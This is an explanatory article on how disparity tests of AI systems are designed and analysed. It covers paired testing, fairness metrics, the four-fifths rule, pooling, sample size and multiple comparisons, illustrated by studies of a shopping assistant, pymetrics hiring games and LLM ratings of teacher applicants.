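# Testing AI systems for demographic disparities: human testers, AI testers and the need to repeat the test

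## What a disparity test is and what the testers do

A disparity test is a planned comparison of how an AI system treats different demographic groups, or how well it works for them. The groups might be women and men, or younger and older speakers of two dialects. Researchers, regulators and companies run these tests on systems that screen job applications, transcribe speech, classify faces or deal with customers.

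Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to handle returns. Two customers ask it to refund the same lamp, and both are entitled to the refund under the shop's policy. The assistant gives the correct refund to the customer who writes in Standard American English, but refunds the wrong item for the customer who writes in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. That one error proves little, because assistants make mistakes with all kinds of customers. But if such errors happen more often to the second group, over many customers and many requests, there is a disparity. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind in a shopping assistant that people used for exchanges, order changes and similar tasks. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers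 of African American Vernacular English.

The definition covers two problems, and a system can have one without the other. The first is treating people differently, as when a hiring tool ranks the same CV lower under a different name. The second is working less well for some people, as when a speech recogniser mishears one accent. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, point out that people often call the second problem bias too, although it is a different kind of problem from the discriminatory treatment that social scientists first looked for. A success rate (the share of tasks the system completes correctly for a group) cannot show whether the shopping assistant fails to give a customer a refund because it responds to signs of who the customer is or just because it copes badly with some phrasings.

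Much of the literature uses the word "audit", which is broader than "disparity test". In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) uses it for checks of a company's governance, of a model and of a finished product, against almost any standard. A disparity test is one kind of audit that centres on comparing groups.

### Benchmarks, past records and offensive output

An accuracy benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers, and it normally yields one score for the system. That score can hide the differences between groups that a disparity test looks for. In the shopping study, the American participants had a combined success rate of 45.2%, which was not the rate for either dialect group. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service systems in which an AI normally plays the customer, so the usual score does not measure how well a system serves any group of people.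 A benchmark can become a disparity test if it includes people from different groups, or material from them, and someone splits the results by group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for commercial face classifiers in *Gender Shades* (2018).

A review of past decisions starts from records of who got the loan or the interview. The people and the stakes are real, and the review can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to test for. In *AI Auditing*, Head and Metaxa cite a widely used American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for it. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

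Records are much weaker evidence of causes. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, uses a three-part definition of racial discrimination: people receive different treatment, the treatment is based on race, and one racial group ends up worse off. Records can show race and disadvantage but cannot directly show the differential treatment, so the analyst has to adjust for every other relevant difference between the groups and attribute whatever remains to discrimination. One missing variable can make the result misleading. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example from parole hearings. Favourable rulings seemed to fall from about 65% to nearly zero as each meal break approached, and the finding became famous as evidence that hunger makes judges harsher. Later investigators noticed that prisoners without a lawyer, who win much less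 often, came last in each session. In a planned test, the researcher chooses the cases and can make them alike from the start.

Unlike a disparity test, a search for offensive output needs no comparison group. The tester tries to provoke a slur or a demeaning stereotype, and a single success counts as a finding. *Testing discrimination in practice* classes text that reflects cultural prejudice as representational harm and distinguishes it from degraded service and adverse decisions. An assistant may be courteous to every customer but refund the wrong item more often for some groups than for others, and a tester who only checked the transcripts for insults would miss this.

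### The system under test

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. Given some words, it computes the probability of each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment). The text it receives, called the prompt, contains the user's question and usually instructions that the user never sees, such as a shop's returns policy.

The provider is the company that offers the model to customers, as OpenAI does with GPT-4o, the model behind the assistant in the shopping study. The deploying organisation is the shop, bank or employer that builds the model into a service. Diakopoulos notes that auditors may need access to both, because deployers often rely on models from other developers. A test of a shop's assistant covers the model together with the shop's instructions and software, so the gap may differ at another shop that uses the same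 model.

An agent is a language model that can act as well as answer, by issuing commands that other software carries out. It can look up an order, change it or refund it. Testers can measure these actions more reliably than the tone of a conversation. In τ-Bench, a task succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain all the information the customer asked for.

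The same prompt can produce different answers because the software that runs the model usually draws each next word at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities. Each word depends on the earlier ones, so a difference in one word can lead to a different answer. An agent, for example, may ask which lamp the customer means in one run and guess in another. Seshadri and colleagues ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o playing both customer and agent, and found tasks with every number of successes from zero to five. One conversation per customer gives very little information about tasks in the middle of that range.

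### The jobs people do in a test

A human tester may use the system, which involves wording a request, reacting to the response, and correcting misunderstandings or failing to notice them. Participants in the shopping study received a written task and otherwise conversed as they normally would.

Other tests rely on data from people who do not use the system themselves. A face classifier can be tested with photographs, a speech recogniser with recordings, and a language identifier with written text. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a 2016 study of langid.py, a tool that guesses which language a text is in. The tool labelled 13.2% of tweets in African American English as not English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in what the researchers called White-aligned English.

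In a name-based test of a language model, the researcher typically writes the whole prompt and changes only the name. In the shopping study, the researchers took tasks from the benchmark and removed names and hints of personality. Participants then wrote the prompts in their own words, which allowed dialect to vary between prompts.

The remaining job is to judge the output. A human rater who was not the user grades an answer, perhaps for helpfulness or rudeness. Some tests don't need raters because a program can compare a database with the correct result. When a test does need them, it matters who they are, because perceptions of offensiveness vary with race, gender and politics, according to earlier research cited by Seshadri and colleagues.

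An AI could take over three of these jobs, at least in form. Prompt writing is the easiest to hand over, because a person can check the text before the test begins. For one experiment, Seshadri and colleagues had ChatGPT supply first names typical of India, Kenya and Nigeria. A language model can also play the person who talks to the system, as a simulated user, or score the output in place of a human rater, as an AI judge, but it may not do either job as a person would. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and reports differences in both roles.

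AI testers are harder to substitute for people when the system being tested processes faces or voices. A tester can play a synthetic voice to a speech recogniser, but the error rate then depends partly on how well the voice generator imitates the accent. The test therefore still needs real faces and voices, though these can be recordings, which a tester can reuse. A conversation with an agent has to be held again for each test because it depends on what the agent says.

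### From landlords to online platforms

Gaddis traces disparity tests to the 1940s and 1950s, when activists and private organisations in the United States began sending people to check for discrimination in person. In England in the late 1960s, W. W. Daniel's research team doubted that interviews would measure discrimination accurately, so it sent trios of applicants, usually one white English, one white immigrant and one Black, to seek housing, jobs and services. The results contributed to the Race Relations Act of 1968, which extended the legal ban on racial discrimination to employment and housing.

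Some accounts start the history later, with the first national study, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran in 1977. According to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), 300 Black and 300 white testers answered newspaper advertisements in matched pairs across 40 metropolitan areas. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, put the total at 3,264 tests. In the procedure they describe, two testers with matching incomes and requirements approach the same agent about the same type of home, and each separately writes down what happened immediately afterwards. HUD calls this method paired testing, in which the two testers have equivalent social and economic characteristics and differ only in the characteristic being studied.

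Landlords and agents may also treat two testers differently for reasons unrelated to race. Another customer may rent the flat between the two visits, or an agent in a hurry may show the second visitor fewer homes. In HUD's 2000 study, researchers therefore added some three-part tests in two metropolitan areas, in which two of the three testers were of the same race. Any difference in how the agent treated those two could not be due to race. Turner and James conclude that most, and possibly all, of the cases in which minority testers had come out ahead were due to chance. Sending a language model the same prompt twice serves the same purpose and costs far less.

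In 1989 and 1990 the Urban Institute, a research organisation, also used matched testers in two studies of hiring. In one, testers applied for almost 300 entry-level jobs in Chicago and San Diego to compare how employers treated Hispanic and white applicants. In the other, testers completed nearly 450 tests in Chicago and Washington to compare the treatment of Black and white applicants. Both studies found discrimination at the interview stage and in job offers.

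Live testers are hard to match. When Ayres and Siegelman studied car dealers, their 38 testers memorised scripted answers, dressed alike and arrived in similar rented cars, but two people will still differ in ways that no script covers. Testers may also know what the researchers expect to find. Fictitious applications avoid both problems. Gaddis dates the first such study to 1969, when two British researchers posted 256 applications for 128 jobs. In the best-known study, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented CVs. Those with names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

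Tests that use written applications have two limits. A name may suggest social class as well as race, and an invented applicant cannot attend an interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 hiring studies that found substantial further discrimination after the callback, though only 13 of the studies followed the process as far as a job offer. A test that stops at an AI system's first answer can likewise miss disparities that appear later.

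Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using the method to test online platforms and set out five designs for doing so. They saw one large difference from the housing studies, which had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so no particular landlord mattered much. An audit of a search engine is about that search engine, and its owner has strong reasons to object.

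| Audit type | What the researcher does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Examines the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and code seldom reveals its behaviour without the data it runs on |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their queries and results | No control over conditions, so causes stay unclear; the sample must be diverse |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automatic queries and saves the results | Legal risk, and again no controlled variation |
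| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Legal risk, and false data enters the platform |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits many people to act as users | Cost, unless they volunteer |

The sock puppet and crowdsourced designs differ only in whether the tester is human. Sandvig and colleagues favoured humans, largely on legal grounds. An American computer-crime law put researchers at risk if their programs posed as users, but probably not if they paid people to do the same. Realism was a smaller concern when the user's part could be as short as a search query. Conversations in the shopping study ran to about 15 turns, long enough for the way a program converses to affect the result. Diakopoulos's preference for real people has more to do with realism. Writing about feed algorithms, he argues that data donated by actual users reflects real conditions better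 than data from simulated users, and leaves the company under audit less room to dispute the findings.

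## Which gap is measured, and when it is more than chance

Anyone testing for disparities has to choose which numbers to compare. A bank that lends to equal shares of men and women may still refuse a larger share of the women who would have repaid than of the men who would have. A tester would find this disparity by comparing rates of mistaken refusal, but not by comparing approval rates.

### Four ways to measure a gap

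The simplest measure, the impact ratio, requires only a count of decisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects, such as for an interview or a loan. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

selection rate = members selected ÷ members who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the most-selected group's selection rate

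If a hiring tool recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. A low ratio can reveal a gap even if nobody intended it or knows its cause. But the ratio doesn't account for merit. A tool that chose men for their skills and women by lottery would have a ratio of 1 if it chose the same share of each. And if one group has more qualified applicants, even a tool that never made a mistake would show a gap. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a key limitation of requiring equal selection rates.

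The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a system approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, which looks harmless, but the system refuses the second group five times as often.

To take merit into account, the tester needs to know the right answer for each person, such as whether an applicant could do the job. The tester can then count two kinds of mistake separately for each group.

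false positive rate = unqualified people selected ÷ all unqualified people

false negative rate = qualified people rejected ÷ all qualified people

In hiring, the false negative rate matters most to applicants, because it is the chance that the tool rejects a qualified person. In fraud detection, where "positive" means an accusation, the false positive rate matters more. A tool satisfies separation, also called equalised odds, when both rates are the same for all groups.

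Error rates can show that a system's mistakes fall mainly on one group, but they are only as accurate as the answers the tester treats as right. Those answers are often expensive to obtain or disputed, and an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Xi and colleagues suggest asking people which of two cases is better, since people compare cases more consistently than they grade them. They prove that for yes-or-no decisions, a test using these comparisons agrees with the ordinary test of error rates, though it needs twice as many pairs as the ordinary test needs single cases.

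When everyone is entitled to a good result, as customers of a shop are, comparing success rates between groups is enough, because nobody has to judge merit.

success rate = tasks completed correctly for the group ÷ tasks the group attempted

A gap in success rates shows that one group gets worse service, whatever the cause. *Testing discrimination in practice* argues against adjusting this gap for features such as how formally people write. If a language tool works poorly on informal text and one group writes more informally, that may explain the gap, but the tool still serves that group worse. However, success rates don't measure effort, so a customer who succeeded after rephrasing a request six times counts the same as one who asked once.

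The last measure, for paired tests, compares the outcomes of the two versions in each pair.

difference within pairs = average of (outcome for one version − outcome for the other)

Suppose a researcher sends 200 pairs of CVs to a screening tool. Both CVs get through in 90 pairs and neither does in 80. In 20 pairs only the CV with the White-sounding name gets through, and in 10 only the one with the Black-sounding name. The difference in pass rates is (20 − 10) ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points. In Ayres and Siegelman's study of car dealers, the outcome was a price, and Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men.

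*Testing discrimination in practice* describes most such studies as tests of blindness, meaning whether the decision maker directly uses race or another sensitive attribute. They miss the effect of anything the researcher kept the same in both versions. A tool that ignores names but penalises career breaks would pass a test that only swapped men's and women's names, even if it rejected many more real women than men.

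### Why error rates and reliability conflict

People who use a score usually want it to mean the same thing for everyone. If 80% of high-scoring men can do the job, then 80% of high-scoring women should be able to as well. This demand and the demand for equal error rates are both reasonable, but a tool generally cannot meet both when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the share of people who truly have the quality the tool is meant to detect differs between groups.

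In this invented example, a tool gives each applicant a high or a low score, and the employer interviews only those with high scores. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers can do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 32 |
| High scorers | 50, of whom 40 able | 20, of whom 16 able |
| Low scorers | 50, of whom 10 able | 80, of whom 16 able |
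| False negative rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 68 = 6% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups, yet the tool misses half of the able applicants in Group B and only a fifth of those in Group A. The employer could try to fix this by also interviewing some low scorers from Group B. Because the score doesn't distinguish the able low scorers from the rest, the employer would have to interview about 48 of the 80 to reach 80% of the group's able applicants. Only 38% of Group B interviewees could then do the job, compared with 80% of those from Group A.

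The conflict follows from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision. In it, *p* is the base rate and *r* is the share of selected people who are truly qualified.

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same *r* and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In practice, all three measures can match only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Unequal error rates therefore don't necessarily mean that the tool is badly built. But the able applicants in Group B still lose out, and someone has to decide whether that matters more than having a score that means the same thing for both groups.

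### Equal results in pursuit of the wrong goal

Base rates and error rates both depend on what the tester counts as the right answer. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) object that a system can do equally well for every group and still pursue the wrong goal. Their main example, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, is an American healthcare algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicted cost instead of need. Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm could accurately predict low costs for a sick Black patient. Ragnedda and Ruiu write that the model "was competently predicting the wrong thing". With a closer measure of need, Black patients' share of the extra support would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

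An audit that took cost as the right answer could have passed this algorithm. Comparing groups can still be useful, since the study that exposed the problem did so, using illness instead of cost. The example supports choosing the outcome carefully and checking the system against something other than the target its builders gave it.

The objection is stronger when the goal is wrong for everybody. Ragnedda and Ruiu mention punitive welfare policies and surveillance that nobody should have automated, yet a comparison of groups could show no disparity in either. They want audits to record who chose the objective, who controls the system, who gains from it and who can contest its decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice* gives an older example, the system that matched American medical graduates to hospitals in the 1950s. Couples who wanted to live near each other had no accurate way to express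 a joint preference. This was unfair to them regardless of how the system treated anyone else, and none of the chapter's tests could have detected it.

### The four-fifths rule and the danger of pooling

The best-known threshold for a disparity comes from American employment law. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule and also uses a *z*-test to check that the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

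*z* = difference in selection rates ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s* is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. If the tool treated both groups alike, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The two conditions are needed to avoid different errors. If a tool picks five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60, but *z* is only 0.9 and the gap could easily be due to chance. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, a gap of half a percentage point can be statistically significant and still matter little.

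A tester also has to decide which applications to count together. In the following invented example, an employer uses one tool to fill two roles.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role X | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Role Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both roles pooled | 120 of 400 (30%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 0.83 |

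The pooled ratio is above 0.8, so the tool passes, and the pooled gap is not statistically significant (*z* = 1.6). In role X, however, the ratio is 0.60 and *z* is 4.5, so the tool clearly fails both conditions. Pooling hides this because three-quarters of Group B applied for role X, where the tool selects far more people, while Group A split evenly between the roles. This difference raises Group B's overall selection rate relative to Group A's.

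The rule's legal standing in the United States is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims brought by private individuals or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The ratio can still be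 used as a measurement, though the 0.8 threshold was always a convention.

### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, found the pooling problem on a large scale. They obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1. The researchers counted scores below 0.5 as rejections because positions drew about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the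 tool had not recommended.

When all positions were pooled, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had reported. The Stanford team then examined each position separately, because the Guidelines apply job by job.

| Group | Selection rate, pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
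|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the failing positions at the rate of the most-selected group, it would have put through another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. The 26% is a share of Black applicants' applications, although a trade magazine report, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), gives it as a share of the applicants themselves. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one failing position was higher, at 30.7%.

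Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told Dunham to imagine a model that selects too many people from a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. Pooling can hide a gap even without such opposite errors, as role Y in the invented example shows. Grouping positions by occupation still hid the failures in every field except architecture and engineering, where the average ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

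The company had also passed an outside audit. In 2020 Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, examined its source code under a grant that pymetrics paid in advance. They confirmed that every model had to meet the four-fifths rule before release, and they failed to trick the software into approving a biased model. The two results are compatible. Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a reserved set of earlier players whose race and gender it knew. Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who actually applied, and applicants for a particular job may differ from that reserved set. Some models with a true ratio slightly below 0.8 could also have passed by chance, because the company retrained any model that failed until one passed. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not say which explanation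 is right.

Only 40.2% of applicants in the study stated their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 did. They expect that this led them to underestimate the problem, although people who state their race may also differ from those who don't. They had no measure of applicants' ability, so they could compare selection rates but not error rates. Their results show that the tool rejected some groups more often for particular jobs, but not how many of the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Another vendor's tools might behave differently, especially if they read CVs.

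The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than one would expect if each decision were independent. Even a job-by-job comparison of groups would miss this. Someone whose playing style the models score poorly may be rejected by every employer that uses them, whatever group that person belongs to.

### How many people a test needs

The Stanford team had millions of records, but a test in which people hold conversations with an assistant may have a few hundred. Before recruiting anyone, the tester can work out how many are needed. The answer depends on the smallest gap worth finding and on how much risk of error is acceptable. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists (the power). With success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the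 number of task completions for each group is then:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. For success rates of 50% and 40%, roughly the gap that Seshadri and colleagues found between White and Black American users of a shopping assistant, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 completions per group. For 50% and 45%, it is about 1,560. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of completions needed because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A test with 100 completions per group could therefore easily miss a ten-point gap, so failing to find one would be poor evidence that the assistant treats people equally.

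Error rates need even larger samples, because each is calculated from only part of the group. In the invented Group B, 32% of applicants are able, so a tester would need about 1,200 applicants to get 385 able ones.

The formula assumes that completions are independent, which is false when one tester does several tasks. Someone whose phrasing confuses the assistant on one task will probably confuse it on the next, so four tasks from one person provide less information than one task from each of four people. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it by multiplying the required sample size by the design effect.

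design effect = 1 + (tasks per tester − 1) × within-person correlation

The within-person correlation is 0 if a tester's result on one task doesn't help predict their result on the next, and 1 if all of a tester's results are the same. With four tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. Each group therefore needs about 500 completions instead of 385, or about 125 testers. A study that ignored the correlation would recruit only 96 per group. If its analysis also treated the completions as independent, the chance of a false alarm would be about 9% instead of 5%.

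Giving each person more tasks helps less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, the test would still need about 56 testers per group if each did twenty tasks, and at least 39 however many tasks they did. Running the same conversation through the system again has a similar limit, because it improves the estimate for that conversation but adds no people to the group.

### Many comparisons and small groups

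A test usually involves several comparisons. Xi and colleagues note that a check for equalised odds involves two tests, one for each error rate. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With twenty such tests it is 64%, so a tester who tries enough groups and tasks will probably find a "significant" gap even if the system treats all groups equally.

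The Bonferroni correction, the crudest remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each result needs a *p*-value below 0.005. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The correction guards well against false alarms but misses many real gaps.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the gaps reported. The tester ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests and multiplied by 0.05. The largest *p*-value that falls below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest of ten *p*-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010,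 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first three results count as significant. Without any correction five would count, and with Bonferroni only one.

The correction made a large difference to the Stanford figures. The researchers could check 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 39 significant results by chance alone. They found that 136 positions (17.6%) failed before the correction and 82 (10.6%) after it. For Hispanic applicants the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of the apparent failures could have been chance. The conclusion about Black applicants holds up much better. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcing the law, because the EEOC can pick individual employers to investigate.

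These problems are worst for intersectional groups, which combine two or more attributes. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 groups. Comparing 23 of them with the remaining one under a Bonferroni correction raises the requirement for a ten-point gap from 385 completions per group to about 750, before any allowance for clustering. Each group is also smaller. If 12% of 800 testers are Black, half of those are women and 30% of the women are over 55, the test includes about 14 Black women over 55. If each does four tasks, the test can reliably detect only a gap of about 21 percentage points or more, even without a correction for multiple comparisons and however many people are in the comparison group. Recruiting equal numbers from each group avoids this shrinkage, but finding the people remains a problem.

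Even the Stanford researchers could check fewer positions at this level. Judging by their percentages, they could check about 660 for Black women, compared with 772 for all Black applicants. Of Black women's applications, 43.8% went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, while the equivalent figure for all Black applicants was 25.9%. Some of the increase probably comes from the method, because the highest rate among many small groups tends to exceed the highest among a few large ones, which makes every other group look worse by comparison. White women's average impact ratio, for example, was 0.91, compared with 0.96 for all White applicants.

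## Paired tests with invented people

Recruiting enough people from a small group can be the hardest part of a disparity test, but for some tests a researcher can invent them. A paired test of hiring software might use 400 applications from Black women over 55, each identical to an application from a White man of the same age except for the details that indicate race and gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV study used this method with human employers. The method is much faster with language models, since a model can process thousands of applications in a day.

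### Building the test

The researcher first chooses a decision that the system might really make, such as whether to interview an applicant, and then chooses the form of the answer. Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but a rating from 1 to 5 can show a preference too weak to change the decision.

Researchers can invent the case or edit a real application or patient record. Edited records keep the odd phrasing and clutter of real documents, but the researcher has to remove every detail that might contradict the new identity.

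The tester must then choose how to signal group membership. Stating a person's race or sex is unambiguous, but few real applicants put their race on a CV. A name looks more natural, but the system may not associate it with the intended group. *Bias in the Tails*, a 2026 study of CV screening, used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gave men and women of the same race the same surnames. Dialect can also signal group membership. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. But changing the dialect also changes the words, which makes it harder to keep the rest of the case the same.

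Everything else has to stay fixed, including things that have nothing to do with the person. In the experiments behind the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, most models tended to prefer the candidate listed first in the prompt when the outcome was favourable. The ethnicity gap was extremely small by comparison, and it disappeared when the prompt did not state ethnicity. A tester who always listed the White candidate first could easily mistake this order effect for a preference for White people. Showing every pair in both orders prevents this, as does showing the model one candidate at a time.

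One pair proves little, so researchers use many cases and often run each version several times. Some instead set the model's temperature (how randomly it picks its words) to zero. Its answer to a given prompt then hardly varies, but a slightly different prompt might still produce another answer.

Two extra versions make the results easier to interpret. One has no name, which helps show whether a gap comes from favouring one group or penalising another. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated named CVs lower than the nameless version and others rated them higher. The other version contains a difference that ought to matter, such as a missing qualification. It would expose a model that rates every CV 4 out of 5, which would otherwise pass any paired test. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) criticises earlier CV studies for rarely confirming that their method could detect bias.

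If a difference persists over enough pairs, the signal must have caused it, because nothing else differed. But to conclude that the system treats Black applicants differently, the researcher must also assume that the signal conveys only group membership.

### Eleven models and 801 would-be teachers

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, built one of the more realistic tests of this kind. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. An earlier version of the paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, describes the applications. Of the 1,373 applications, the researchers kept the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview, and they transcribed the interviews.

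They turned each application into eight, one for each combination of sex and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random, because a college can reveal race or sex. The names came from North Carolina's voter file. The team trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from names, and for each group kept the 20 full names that gave the strongest signal.

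The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using the versions current in July 2024. They asked each model to summarise the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rate professionalism, experience and fit, and then rate from 1 to 5 whether the district should hire the person. Ratings of the same application varied by about half a point between runs, more than the gaps the team hoped to detect. Over 801 pairs, however, this noise adds an error of only about 0.5 × √2 ÷ √801, or 0.025 points, to the average difference.

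The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants slightly above White ones. According to the supplement by Gaebler and colleagues, these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. The effect would be largest if only applicants with the top rating were hired.

The team also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, to confirm that the signals worked. When the models gave an answer, it closely matched the intended group, though some of the weaker models refused or wrote nonsense. The researchers then varied the test itself:

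- They reworded the prompt in four ways, by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back.
- They left out the written summary.
- They gave the model only the CV, without the interview.
- They replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.
- They told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination.

The pattern persisted each time, but the team ran these variations only on GPT-3.5. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* takes this robustness as a sign that the disparities come from how the models were trained. Variations on one model are limited evidence about all 11. Gaebler and colleagues offer training only as a hypothesis. They suspect that developers may have overcorrected for biases during post-training, the stage in which they adjust a model's behaviour after it has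 learned from text. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would test this more directly.

When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, GPT-3.5's impact ratios changed little. A statistical model could still predict race and sex accurately from what remained, perhaps from earlier jobs or ways of speaking. These remaining clues may also have weakened the paired test. An invented Black woman might have kept a White man's interview answers, and such mixed signals could make the measured gap smaller.

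### Why similar tests give opposite answers

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a preference in the other direction. According to the summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), White-associated names were favoured in 85% of comparisons and Black men fared worst.

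Their study tested embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search program can then rank CVs by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. Embedding models don't write answers or recommend whom to hire, so post-training that teaches a chatbot to give unprejudiced answers may do nothing for them. The Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025) quotes a related explanation, that nobody had fine-tuned these models on data from a particular field and so they showed the biases of society at large.

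The 85% also differs from an average rating because it is the share of comparisons that favoured White names and does not show by how much. Suppose two CVs differ only in the name and score 0.7312 and 0.7309 for closeness to the job description. The gap is tiny, but the first CV will rank higher every time. If the employer only opens the top ten CVs, that gap can still keep the second candidate from getting an interview.

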